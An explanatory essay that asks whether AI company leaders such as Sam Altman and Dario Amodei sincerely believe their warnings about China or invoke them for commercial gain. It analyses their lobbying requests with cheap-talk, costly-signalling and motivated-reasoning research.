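# Do AI company leaders believe their warnings about China? Conviction and commercial interest in the American frontier labs

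## What do AI company leaders say about China, and what do they ask for?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are American: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind. Their leaders often say that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI, and they often say it while asking the government for something. The China framing means presenting a decision about AI as a move in a contest with China. It draws on techno-nationalism, an older idea that a country's security and standing depend on leading in a technology, so its companies' success is a national interest. On that view, a company can reasonably ask the government for help because the help serves the country.

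Sceptics hear the warnings about China as a sales pitch. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Transformer's 2026 history of the race framing, accepts that some of its advocates are true believers and says others want contracts, looser regulation and investment returns. One person could easily have both kinds of motive. How far do the warnings express what these leaders believe, and how far do they serve the companies?

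The second possibility is worth taking seriously because of the companies' finances. Training and running AI models takes computing power, or compute, which comes mainly from advanced chips in data centres. Google can pay for its chips with advertising revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic sell subscriptions and charge businesses for using their models, but they have also relied on outside investors, and Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that one of the company's mid-sized models had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to cost at least tens of billions.

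### What the companies can gain from government

A company with bills of that size has a lot riding on what Washington does. The main things it can hope for are these:

- Contracts. The Pentagon's budget request for AI went from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract by January 2026, according to The Decoder.
- Favourable chip rules. Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools abroad, here mainly to China. Tight controls leave Chinese AI developers short of compute. Loose ones give the chip seller Nvidia a bigger market, and Nvidia opposes the controls.
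- Permits and electricity for data centres. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, in early 2025, Amodei put the industry's need at perhaps 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2027. By his account that is about as much as the whole US grid gained in 2024.
- Copyright exemptions. Labs train models on enormous quantities of other people's writing and pictures, and an exemption would spare them lawsuits and licence fees. OpenAI asked for looser copyright rules in its 2025 submission to the White House, citing China.
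- Relief from state laws. Companies would rather follow one light federal rule than fifty different ones. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, has argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead.
- Protection from rivals. Chip limits hold back Chinese competitors. So would action against distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another in order to copy its abilities cheaply. A large company may also want protection from its own government's competition lawyers.

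Some of these gains go to the whole industry, and others go to one company at another's expense. A lab that buys chips and a firm that sells them can both cite China to argue for opposite rules.

### Where the China framing came from

In July 2017 China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, and DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) made it available in English less than two weeks later. The plan's goal of making China the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030 caught American attention. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, pointed out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any target. But American defence contractors and technology executives could now cite an official document with a target date.

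Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), was one of the first to use the argument about Chinese competition under political pressure. On 10 April 2018 he appeared before the Senate because a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained the data of as many as 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him what legislation would help and what would not. According to the official record of the U.S. Congress, Zuckerberg listed simple explanations of how companies use data, full user control, and room for innovation. He said that sensitive features such as face recognition should require special consent, but that American companies still had to be able to innovate in them or they would "fall behind Chinese competitors".

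A photographer captured the notes Zuckerberg had brought to his Senate hearing. They included an answer in case a senator proposed splitting up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies" (Bloomberg, *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup*, 2018). The argument was awkward for Zuckerberg, who had recently courted China himself. Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* recalled his jog through Beijing smog, his lectures in Mandarin and the reports that Facebook was building censorship software in the hope of entering the Chinese market. Yet the same article argued that Chinese internet giants do answer to the Communist Party, and that this would matter if one of them became the next Facebook.

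In 2021 the argument gained official backing from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up in 2018. Its fifteen members came from technology, business, national security and universities, and its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and his vice chair, Robert Work, told Americans that they "must win the AI competition" with China. They described China as a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications. They recommended $40 billion of federal money for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for making chips in the United States, and they expected federal spending to eventually reach hundreds of billions. They also wrote that the government had to work in partnership with American companies.

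Some of the commissioners worked for companies that stood to benefit. One of them, Safra Catz, then chief executive of the software company Oracle, told Defense One (2021) that the report was a "wake-up call". VentureBeat reported that two others, Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, abstained from two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest. The abstentions partly addressed those conflicts, but they covered only two chapters of a 756-page report whose general message was that the government should spend much more on AI.

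The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. According to Transformer, senior officials then grew more and more worried about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. (The outlet discloses that its main funder also financed two of the think tanks that shaped this policy, and has close links with Anthropic.) The officials adopted three connected ideas: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals lastingly.

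If that last idea is right, second place is worth very little, and a rival's chip supply is close to a question of survival. If AI is more like electricity, widely useful but not decisive, then shutting a rival out matters less and selling one's own technology widely matters more. Several of President Trump's advisers leaned towards the second view after January 2025. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, described victory as a world that runs on "the American technology stack". By then, "beating China" could mean denying it chips or outselling it, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had each emphasized one more than the other.

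### Altman: build at scale and export "democratic AI"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set out his view in "Who will control the future of AI?", published in *The Washington Post* on 25 July 2024. He previewed the article in an interview with Axios (2024), which also printed long extracts. Its premise is that either a coalition of democracies led by the United States or authoritarian governments will set the terms on which the world uses AI. If authoritarian governments take the lead, Altman wrote, they will make companies hand over user data, find new ways to spy on their own citizens and build cyberweapons to use against other countries. He wrote that they will also keep tight control of the scientific and medical benefits to cement their power.

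Altman wrote that infrastructure "is destiny when it comes to AI", and argued that the United States spent decades at the centre of the digital revolution because of its early fibre-optic lines. Other countries were already racing to build their own data centres, and Altman wanted them to use American technology. He therefore asked for better security, more infrastructure, "commercial diplomacy", and some form of global governance.

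### Amodei: deny China the chips while democracies pull ahead

Amodei helped develop OpenAI's early language models, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. His October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, is mostly about the good that AI could do in medicine and poor countries. In the section on peace, however, he saw no strong reason to think that AI inherently favours democracy, since it helps with propaganda and surveillance as readily as with anything else. He concluded that democracies would have to work deliberately to gain the upper hand.

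Amodei called the method an "entente strategy" and credited it to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research institute. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported it. The coalition would grow until the countries still opposing it were better off giving up the contest. He hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", in which the advantage democracies held after the Cold War would become permanent.

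The January 2025 essay defends the chip part of this plan. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a strong and apparently very cheap model called R1, and Nvidia's shares had dropped by about 17 per cent. Many people concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei argued the reverse:

1. The cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling by perhaps four times a year, so a cheap model from somebody was due.
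2. Companies respond to lower costs by training better models, because better models are worth so much, and their total spending keeps going up. More chips still buy a better model.
3. AI smarter than almost all humans would probably come in 2026 or 2027 and would need millions of chips.
4. Smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, which is roughly what DeepSeek was said to own. They would have great trouble hiding a hundred billion.
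5. So well-enforced controls decide whether China gets there too.

In the world Amodei calls "bipolar", both the United States and China have powerful AI, and he feared that China would put more of its talent and money into military uses and take a commanding lead. In a "unipolar" world, only the United States and its allies have powerful AI, at least for a time. Since AI can help to build better AI, their temporary lead might become durable. This is decisive strategic advantage again, although Amodei presents it as a possibility, not a forecast.

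Amodei also made a safety argument, in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. If the two countries are level, he said, neither has time to be careful, but if the United States is two years ahead, it can use six months of that lead to make sure its own systems are safe. Speeding up also creates a lead but uses up the time for caution, so he preferred to get much of the lead by holding China back.

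Amodei qualified his warnings about China. He wrote that the aim was to keep China from military dominance, not from the medical and scientific benefits of AI, and that people were greatly overstating DeepSeek's threat to American leadership. The second remark is hard to interpret, because someone trying to stir up fear would be unlikely to say that, but the head of a company facing a cheap new competitor also has reasons to keep investors calm.

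### Which requests follow, and who gains

Altman's requests in the table come from the 2024 article. Amodei's come from the January 2025 essay and the proposals to the White House that he summarised at the Council on Foreign Relations. The last column is an inference from what each company sells and buys.

| Request | How the China argument supports it | What the speaker's company could gain |
|---|---|---|
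| Altman: joint work by government and industry on protecting models and data | A thief can take the lead without building anything | Help in guarding OpenAI's most valuable property |
| Altman: many more data centres and power plants | Leadership depends on physical capacity | More of OpenAI's main input, sooner |
| Altman: clear rules on chip exports, foreign investment and data centres abroad | Friendly countries should build on American AI | Foreign customers and sites |
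| Altman: an international body for AI | Democracies should write the norms | Unclear; it could constrain OpenAI or suit it |
| Amodei: strict chip controls, including a ban on Nvidia's H20 | China cannot match the frontier without millions of chips | Chinese competitors short of compute, at no cost in chip sales |
| Amodei: government tests of models for national security risks | Officials learn what Chinese models can do as well | Little directly, and Anthropic would face the tests too |
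| Amodei: help against industrial espionage | China is known for it | Protection for trade secrets |
| Amodei: 50 gigawatts of new power | Data centres should stand in the US or allied countries | More of Anthropic's main input, sooner |
| Amodei: faster approval of new drugs | None; the reason he gave was curing disease | A larger market for AI in medicine |

The two lists largely overlap. Both men want electricity and protection from theft, which any frontier lab would want whatever its chief executive thought about Beijing. The requests on which they differ are better evidence of what each man believes.

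Altman wants American AI exported to friendly states, and The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch as Anthropic holds a harder line* observes that those states are also OpenAI's potential market. Not everything OpenAI offers them is for sale, though. In August 2025 it released two open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so developers in allied countries can use them without paying OpenAI. Altman also asks for global governance. It is unclear how much this would constrain OpenAI, because he offered two very different models for it, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names. He has also told lawmakers that the state should pay for safety testing and should not make companies seek approval for their models. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* describes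 an undertone in Altman's article that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself.

Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China. He told ChinaTalk that Anthropic's main competitors are whoever releases strong models, open-weight or not, and that DeepSeek might now be among the few companies able to train them. A rule that keeps chips from DeepSeek therefore keeps them from a competitor. The Next Web calls his position both a safety argument and a competitive one, and critics cited by The Decoder accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. Amodei has at least been consistent. When Washington moved in January 2026 to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chip to China, he likened the decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026).

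The contrast between Altman and Amodei can be overstated. Altman's article asked for clarity about export controls, not for their repeal, and Amodei's coalition is supposed to share AI's benefits with its friends. Some people who worry about advanced AI also reject Amodei's strategy. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called it fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's own security interests. Amodei could be wrong about the strategy but sincere, and Altman could believe in "democratic AI" while profiting from its export. A chief executive who had thought hard about China could ask the White House for much the same policies as one who had thought only about the next funding round.

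## How could an outsider tell conviction from commercial interest?

Suppose the head of a frontier lab tells a Senate committee that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI, and in the same speech asks for faster permits for power plants. There are at least four explanations of the warning:

- Conviction. She has thought about China and believes what she says. She would believe it if she ran a bakery.
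- Pretence. She doesn't believe it, or has no view, and says it because senators respond to it.
- Motivated belief. She believes it, but she came to believe it because it pays. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means coming sincerely to believe what it suits one to believe.
- Selection. She believed it before she had a company. People with that belief were likelier to found labs and investors were likelier to back them, so the people who now run labs tend to hold it.

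The speaker is sincere in every case except pretence. Showing that a warning is profitable therefore doesn't show that it is dishonest, and money may have influenced even an honest warning.

Selection is easy to overlook because it can make a view more common in a group without changing anyone's mind. Suppose one AI researcher in ten thinks the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest, and these researchers are ten times as likely as their colleagues to start a lab. Slightly more than half of all founders would then hold the view, even if nobody had lied. If something like this happened, agreement among the heads of labs is poor evidence that they are right about China, since many of the people who disagreed never tried to lead a lab.

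### Why warnings and requests show so little

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from a speaker with different interests. In their model, the speaker knows something the listener doesn't and chooses what to tell him. The listener then chooses an action that affects them both.

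Here is a version with made-up numbers. The threat from China lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and only the executive knows the true figure. The official wants a response exactly as strong as the threat. The executive wants it 10 points stronger, because strong responses are good for business. If the official took her figures at face value, she would add 10 to each of them. He knows this, so exact figures are worthless to him. A vaguer message can still work:

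1. The executive says only "low", meaning below 30, or "high", meaning above 30.
2. The official responds with the midpoint of the range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high".
3. If the threat is exactly 30, the executive would like a response of 40. That is 25 points from either midpoint, so she doesn't care which word she uses.
4. Below 30 she does better by saying "low", and above 30 by saying "high". She therefore tells the truth.

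A dividing line at 50 between "low" and "high" threats would fail. The official would respond at the midpoint of each range, 25 for "low" and 75 for "high". An executive who knew that the threat was 45 would want a response of 55, which is closer to 75 than to 25, so she would say "high". If she wanted a response 25 or more points too strong, the official would learn nothing from what she said. Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that talk can carry more information the closer the two parties' interests are.

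The labs have a large interest in a strong American response, so an official should learn little about China from their warnings. But the executive in the example never lies, so her words can carry little information even when she means them. In the model, the official also knows which way she leans and by how much. An outsider who wants to know her motive has to work that out, and her words don't help, because a believer and a pretender can say the same sentence equally easily.

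*Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) adds a second channel to the cheap-talk model, in which the speaker is penalized for misreporting. Sworn testimony and filings to investors are plausible real examples, and a factual claim made there deserves more weight than one in a blog post. But most of what lab leaders say about China is forecast, and it is hard to prove that a forecast was dishonest.

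Leaders who believe their warnings and leaders who only pretend to both have reasons to formally request a policy, even though this takes more effort than giving a speech. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, is the classic account of how this happens. In 1976 Yandle took a government job reviewing proposed regulations. He expected businesses to want the costly ones gone, but some were afraid he would get rid of them. He came to think that industries often want regulation because it protects them from competition and new technology, and he illustrated this with the laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they shut down legal competitors for the day.

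Chip controls fit Yandle's pattern, with people who fear Chinese military AI as the Baptists and DeepSeek's American competitors as the bootleggers. The pattern doesn't show whether a rule is good, since a Sunday closing law might reduce drunkenness as well as enrich bootleggers. In Yandle's example, the Baptists and bootleggers are different people, and an outsider can find out who is selling the whisky. Motives are harder to separate in the head of a lab, who may both fear Chinese military AI and profit from the controls.

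Yandle's idea suggests checking whether a company's moral argument changes when the government does. A 2018 working paper, also called *Bootleggers & Baptists*, found that the moral arguments that win can differ dramatically from one administration to the next, so a company that cares only about getting the rule would probably change its argument to match. If a lab makes the same request of two administrations, citing safety to one and China to the other, that looks more like pretence than conviction, although even a believer will lead with the reason the listener cares about.

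### What a sacrifice can show

A costly signal is an action expensive enough that someone who does not hold the belief it expresses would be unlikely to take it. The idea goes back to *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which examines how employers could identify good workers when they cannot see who is good. In its simplest example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Education makes nobody more productive, but each unit costs the weaker workers 1 and the stronger workers only 0.5. If employers pay 2 to anybody with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else, stronger workers will enrol because they spend 0.75 to gain 1, while weaker workers won't because they would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain. Employers can then use education to tell the two groups apart.

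The diploma separates the two groups only because it costs them different amounts. A lab that turns away a customer worth $100 million, by contrast, loses $100 million whatever its chief executive believes. But if she believes her warnings, she thinks she has kept a dangerous tool from a hostile government, while a chief executive who is pretending gets nothing in return for the lost customer.

A sacrifice is stronger evidence of conviction the more it costs a lab, after subtracting what the lab gains from it. For Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers, that means the revenue the company lost minus the value of any goodwill it gained in Washington. A lab loses little by giving up business that the law was about to forbid, and it loses no chip sales by supporting chip controls, because it doesn't sell chips.

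Bayes' rule is the standard way to say how far a piece of evidence should move somebody. In its simplest form:

```
new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if she believes it
                       ÷ chance of the evidence if she is pretending)
```

The percentages below are invented to show how the rule works. For simplicity, the speaker is either a believer or a pretender, and the outsider initially gives each possibility a 50 per cent chance.

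| Evidence | Chance if she believes it | Chance if she is pretending | Ratio | New probability that she believes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She cites China and asks for a favourable policy | 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 51% |
| She gives up a lot of revenue and gets nothing back | 20% | 4% | 5 | 83% |
| She gives up the same revenue but pleases officials who can help her | 20% | 10% | 2 | 67% |
| She makes no such sacrifice | 80% | 96% | 0.83 | 45% |

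The request barely changes the odds, because nearly everyone in her position would make it. Nine more requests would add little, because a company will keep using an argument that works. Giving up revenue changes the odds a good deal, but less if officials reward it. The absence of a large sacrifice, shown in the last row, is only weak evidence against conviction, because on these numbers most believers never make one either. Perhaps the occasion doesn't arise, or they think the company needs the money to stay in the race.

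Two people who agree about every fact and every ratio could still disagree about whether she believes her warnings, because they started from different estimates. After seeing both the request and the unrewarded sacrifice, a cynic who began at 10 per cent would end at about 37 per cent, and somebody who began at 50 would end at 84.

### Why motivated belief is so hard to detect

The calculation left out motivated belief, probably the explanation that most deserves attention. The standard account is the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which argues that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only when they can build a justification that seems reasonable to them. Few people could talk themselves into believing that China has no AI industry, but it is much easier to argue either way about whether China would use a lead in AI to dominate other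 countries.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series of experiments on how interest shapes judgement. The researchers gave pairs of students the same 27 pages about a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after an accident. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. They had half an hour to settle, and their legal fees rose every five minutes. If they failed, they had to accept a judge's award, which was $30,560. Before bargaining, each student guessed the award and earned a small bonus for getting close, which gave them a reason to guess honestly.

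They still guessed in their own favour. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) gives the results of the 1993 version, which had 160 students. The motorcyclists' guesses averaged $14,527 more than the drivers', and their idea of a fair settlement was $17,709 higher. The "judge" was really an expert who had valued the case, but that doesn't affect the gap between the two sides. Pairs whose guesses were further apart were more likely to end without a deal.

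Perhaps stubborn people simply guess high and also bargain badly. The researchers tested this with another version of the experiment, which Autor (2006) describes in the lecture *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Some students learned their role before they read the file, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. The students who already knew their role found it harder to agree, as we would expect if interest colours the reading. The direction of this bias is better established than its size. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) reports a replication that found a much smaller effect in the same direction. Its statistical analysis leaned towards there being no effect at all, though Hippel and Hoeppner still counted the replication a success.

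Real negotiators behave similarly. Babcock and Loewenstein also reviewed a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides were asked which other districts were comparable with their own, and the unions named better-paying ones than the boards did.

Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to help. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report in *Creating Convergence* that students who had heard about it expected their opponents to be biased but thought themselves immune. Listing the weaknesses in one's own case worked much better. In an experiment with 98 business students, it cut the average gap between the two sides' guesses from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35 per cent to 4 per cent. Stark and Milyavsky tried the same exercise on law students and found that it reduced the bias in their predictions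 but not in their sense of what was fair. A lab leader who can state the best case against her own view of China has at least done an exercise that sometimes reduces this bias.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) gives good reason to doubt that private statements would expose motivated belief. Participants acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company. Each agent first gave public advice, then wrote a confidential valuation that only the experimenter would see, with extra pay for coming close to the view of neutral experts. The experts valued the company at $14 million. In private, buyers' agents valued it at $9.8 million on average, and sellers' agents at $17.6 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their figure by $0.13 million, though it was $4.2 million below the experts'.

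A leaked email in which a chief executive worries about China is therefore good evidence against pretence, but it doesn't help distinguish conviction from motivated belief. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that all three are equally likely at first, and that a believer of either sort would write such an email 80 per cent of the time and a pretender 20 per cent. After the email, the probability of pretence falls from 33 per cent to 11, while conviction and motivated belief each rise to 44 per cent and so remain equally likely.

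Ideally, an outsider would remove the commercial interest and see whether the belief survives. Experimenters can do this. In experiments with more than 4,200 people, Exley and Kessler (2019, *Motivated Errors*) found that some errors that looked like ordinary confusion disappeared or shrank dramatically when people no longer benefited from making them. An outsider studying companies has to wait for something to change what they stand to gain. If the situation in China changes around the same time, it is hard to tell which change affected the leaders' views. Even if only the incentives change, the result may be unclear, because a leader who has defended a view in public for years may keep it to avoid admitting she was wrong.

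Dates can help, because a view that a leader held before she had any stake in it can't have come from the stake. That points to conviction or selection, though the stake may still keep her from reconsidering the view. Critics should allow for their own interests too, since a journalist or a rival company may have as much reason to find cynicism as a lab has to find danger. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, discusses how differently people see bias in others and in themselves.

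### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below are tendencies, inferred from the theories and experiments above, and a single case can break any of them.

| | Conviction | Pretence | Motivated belief | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Warnings come whether or not the company wants something | Warnings cluster around requests and fade when they stop helping | The belief appears after the interest does, and then lasts | The belief is older than the company |
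| Private speech | Matches public speech | Cooler, or silent about China | Matches public speech | Matches public speech |
| Costs borne | Some real losses | Only losses that bring a return | Small losses, with sincere reasons why large ones would be a mistake | Some real losses, though firms that accept too many may not survive |
| Consistency across autocracies | Similar governments cause similar worry, or she explained the difference before any deal | Autocracies that pay escape criticism | She finds honest-seeming reasons to trust the ones that pay, at about the time they pay | As for conviction |
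| Response to contrary evidence | She changes her mind even when it is expensive | The message changes when the audience or the interest does | She accepts welcome evidence quickly and picks holes in the rest | Those who change their minds tend to leave, and believers replace them |

The timing of a warning is weaker evidence of commercial interest than it looks. Congress holds hearings and agencies invite comments when a decision is near, so a sincere person will also speak up then. It is stronger evidence if a leader stays silent when the warning would be awkward for the company.

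If a leader says she opposes China because it is a dictatorship, helping another dictatorship counts against her sincerity, but it may not if her stated reason is that only China could overtake the United States. An outsider therefore has to check which reason she gave and whether it changed when an autocratic customer appeared.

### A company need not have one motive

The discussion so far treats the speaker as one person, but a frontier lab has founders, a board, investors, lawyers, researchers and lobbyists. A chief executive may believe everything she says about China while her lobbyists choose the wording most likely to persuade officials. The writer Robert Wright's ranking compares company submissions, which may reveal more about a firm's strategy than about anyone's beliefs.

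Employees can also adopt the company's view without owning any of its stock. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, some agents received a flat fee and gained nothing from helping their side, yet their private valuations still favoured it. Which side the agents worked for mattered more than how they were paid. The same researchers asked professional auditors to judge some doubtful accounts. Those who imagined working for the company approved 29 per cent of them, against 21 per cent among those who imagined working for an outside investor. Many of a lab's employees could come to believe its position sincerely in much the same way, and their sincerity would be little evidence of why the company first took that position.

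Costly decisions are hard to interpret because several people usually have to agree to them, and their reasons may differ. Suppose a lab stops serving some group of foreign customers. The chief executive may want this because she fears their government, the lawyers because they fear a fine, and the lobbyists because it will please Washington, while the sales team may not object because the accounts were small. The company may then have no single motive, so it makes more sense to ask which of these people could have stopped the decision, and whether the company would still have gone ahead if the accounts had been large.

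## Does the China argument appear when a company wants something from government?

If the warnings about China were mainly a sales pitch, they should be frequent when a company is asking the government for something and rare when it isn't. OpenAI is the easiest to check because it has put many of its requests in writing.

### OpenAI's requests to the White House

In February 2025 the Trump administration invited public suggestions for a national AI Action Plan. On 13 March Christopher Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, sent a 15-page reply with five groups of requests. Transformer found more than 30 mentions of China in it. A count of the individual terms gives 36: "PRC" (People's Republic of China) 19 times, "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) 12 times, "China" three times and "Chinese" twice.

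Nineteen of the 36 are in the cover letter and summary, which fill the first five pages. The other 17 are spread very unevenly across the detailed proposals.

OpenAI wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models for companies that joined a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Lehane counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year. In the summary, he argued that states can enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the laws would slow down only American companies. But the detailed proposal mentions China only once, in connection with economic espionage rather than state laws.

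**Export policy (ten mentions).** Just before leaving office, the Biden administration had issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. OpenAI wanted more countries in the top tier, no national caps on compute in that tier, and continued controls on China. Lehane explained this in sales terms, calling the whole world minus China and its few allies the "total addressable market" and the countries that preferred to build on democratic AI the "serviceable" market. He also suggested that data centres in friendly countries might have to ban Chinese models that threatened privacy or security, which could shut out DeepSeek.

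**Copyright (four mentions).** In his most extreme warning, Lehane argued that Chinese developers would train on copyrighted work whatever the law said, and that if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". OpenAI was defending itself against copyright lawsuits at the time, including one from *The New York Times*. Lehane had a point, since an American copyright ruling would do little to restrain Chinese developers. But losing in court might only have meant paying for licences or using less data. He also asked for more government data, partly in case copyright rules tightened, so OpenAI evidently had some idea how it would carry on.

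**Infrastructure (two mentions).** The requests include tax credits, loans, government promises to buy computing power, faster permits and exemptions from environmental review. Lehane warned that hundreds of billions of dollars were available to invest and would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party without quick action. He also promised hundreds of thousands of jobs.

OpenAI wanted federal agencies to buy AI faster. Security approval took agencies 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the commercial world. The summary cites China's plans to use AI in its administration and military, but the detailed proposal on government adoption does not mention China.

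OpenAI's document gives China as a reason for every request, as Transformer noticed, but outside export policy the details rely on China much less than the summary does. Delays, costs and legal uncertainty would have given OpenAI enough reason to want most of these things even if China had no AI industry. Somebody apparently chose China as the theme to connect the requests. That doesn't make the theme insincere, because anyone writing a cover letter for five unrelated requests has to find something they share. Lehane wrote the document, so it is weak evidence of what Altman believes.

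### How Altman's tone changed

Two years earlier Altman had sounded quite different. In May 2023 he told a Senate hearing that government intervention would be "critical" to reducing the risks of powerful AI (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*). Less than four weeks later he spoke by video to a conference in Beijing hosted by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit supported by China's science ministry. According to The Star's *OpenAI's CEO calls on China to help shape AI safety guidelines* (2023), he said China should play a key role in setting safety rules. He praised its researchers and said that alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, "requires the best minds from around the world".

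Talk of cooperation suited OpenAI, which wanted regulators to trust it at the time. Altman gave the speech on a world tour to promote AI governance, and he had just said in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if its proposed AI law passed. A guest at a Beijing conference is also unlikely to warn his hosts about China. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China, so he probably wasn't trying to protect sales there. The friendly speech committed him to nothing, and neither did the warnings that followed, so it is no better evidence of his beliefs than they are.

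By July 2024, Altman was dividing the world into democratic and authoritarian AI in *The Washington Post*. Within four weeks, OpenAI (2024) cited his article in a letter opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The letter used the article to support OpenAI's case that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier models. The citation doesn't show that Altman wrote the article with California in mind.

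In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He had reversed his view of regulation and now said that making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" (transcript in Lima-Strong, 2025). Yet his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), never names China. He came closest when he wrote that an American-led version of AI must prevail over "an authoritarian one". Otherwise he described what people do with ChatGPT and promoted two OpenAI projects. Stargate was a $500 billion plan for data centres with Oracle and SoftBank, and OpenAI for Countries would help foreign governments build data centres if they invested in Stargate.

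Altman spent most of his spoken opening talking about growing up in St Louis. When the chairman, Ted Cruz, asked who was winning, Altman said American models were the best, though not ahead by "a huge amount of time". If he were using China purely to get his way, he might have made more of it at a hearing on that subject. But he had little need to, because Cruz had already told the room that America had to beat China.

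OpenAI named China again in September in *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), a plan for power plants and data centres. The plan opens with the 429 gigawatts of generating capacity that China added in 2024, about a third of total US capacity. It then asks for faster permits, priority access to scarce turbines and transformers, and federal loan guarantees so that AI companies can buy American-made chips. The comparison is relevant because data centres need a great deal of electricity, but the figure covers China's whole economy. OpenAI (2025) repeated the figure to the White House in October.

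The table counts how often five of these documents name China. It includes an August 2025 letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom.

| Date | Reader | What OpenAI wanted | Times China is named |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | A California state senator | Defeat of SB 1047 | 1 |
| March 2025 | The White House | The five groups of requests | 36 |
| May 2025 | The US Senate | Infrastructure and light regulation (written testimony) | 0 |
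| August 2025 | California's governor | Exemption for labs that already follow similar rules | 1 |
| September 2025 | The public and federal officials | Loan guarantees, permits, equipment | 6 |

OpenAI wanted something every time, so a request alone can't explain why the number of references to China varies so much. DeepSeek and the change of president can't fully explain it either, because one California letter came before both events and the other after, yet they covered much the same subject and each named China once. The White House document names China 26 times even without its section on export policy, though it is also several times longer. The intended reader seems to have mattered a good deal. A lobbyist who sincerely feared China would still talk to a governor about California's economy and to the White House about national security, so the count is a poor measure of conviction.

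OpenAI's reasoning also shifted in ways that are harder to excuse. In March 2025, Lehane listed state laws among China's advantages and complained that some were modelled on European regulation. In August, he asked California to treat labs that signed the European Union's code of practice as complying with state rules. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), he presented alignment with Europe as a way to support democratic AI against autocratic AI. OpenAI had announced the week before that it meant to sign the code. The most charitable reading is that Lehane objected all along to having many different rules, and that one European code is easier to live with than fifty state laws. But in five months he went from arguing that European-style regulation helped China to arguing that it helped democracy, and OpenAI's interest in it changed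 over the same period.

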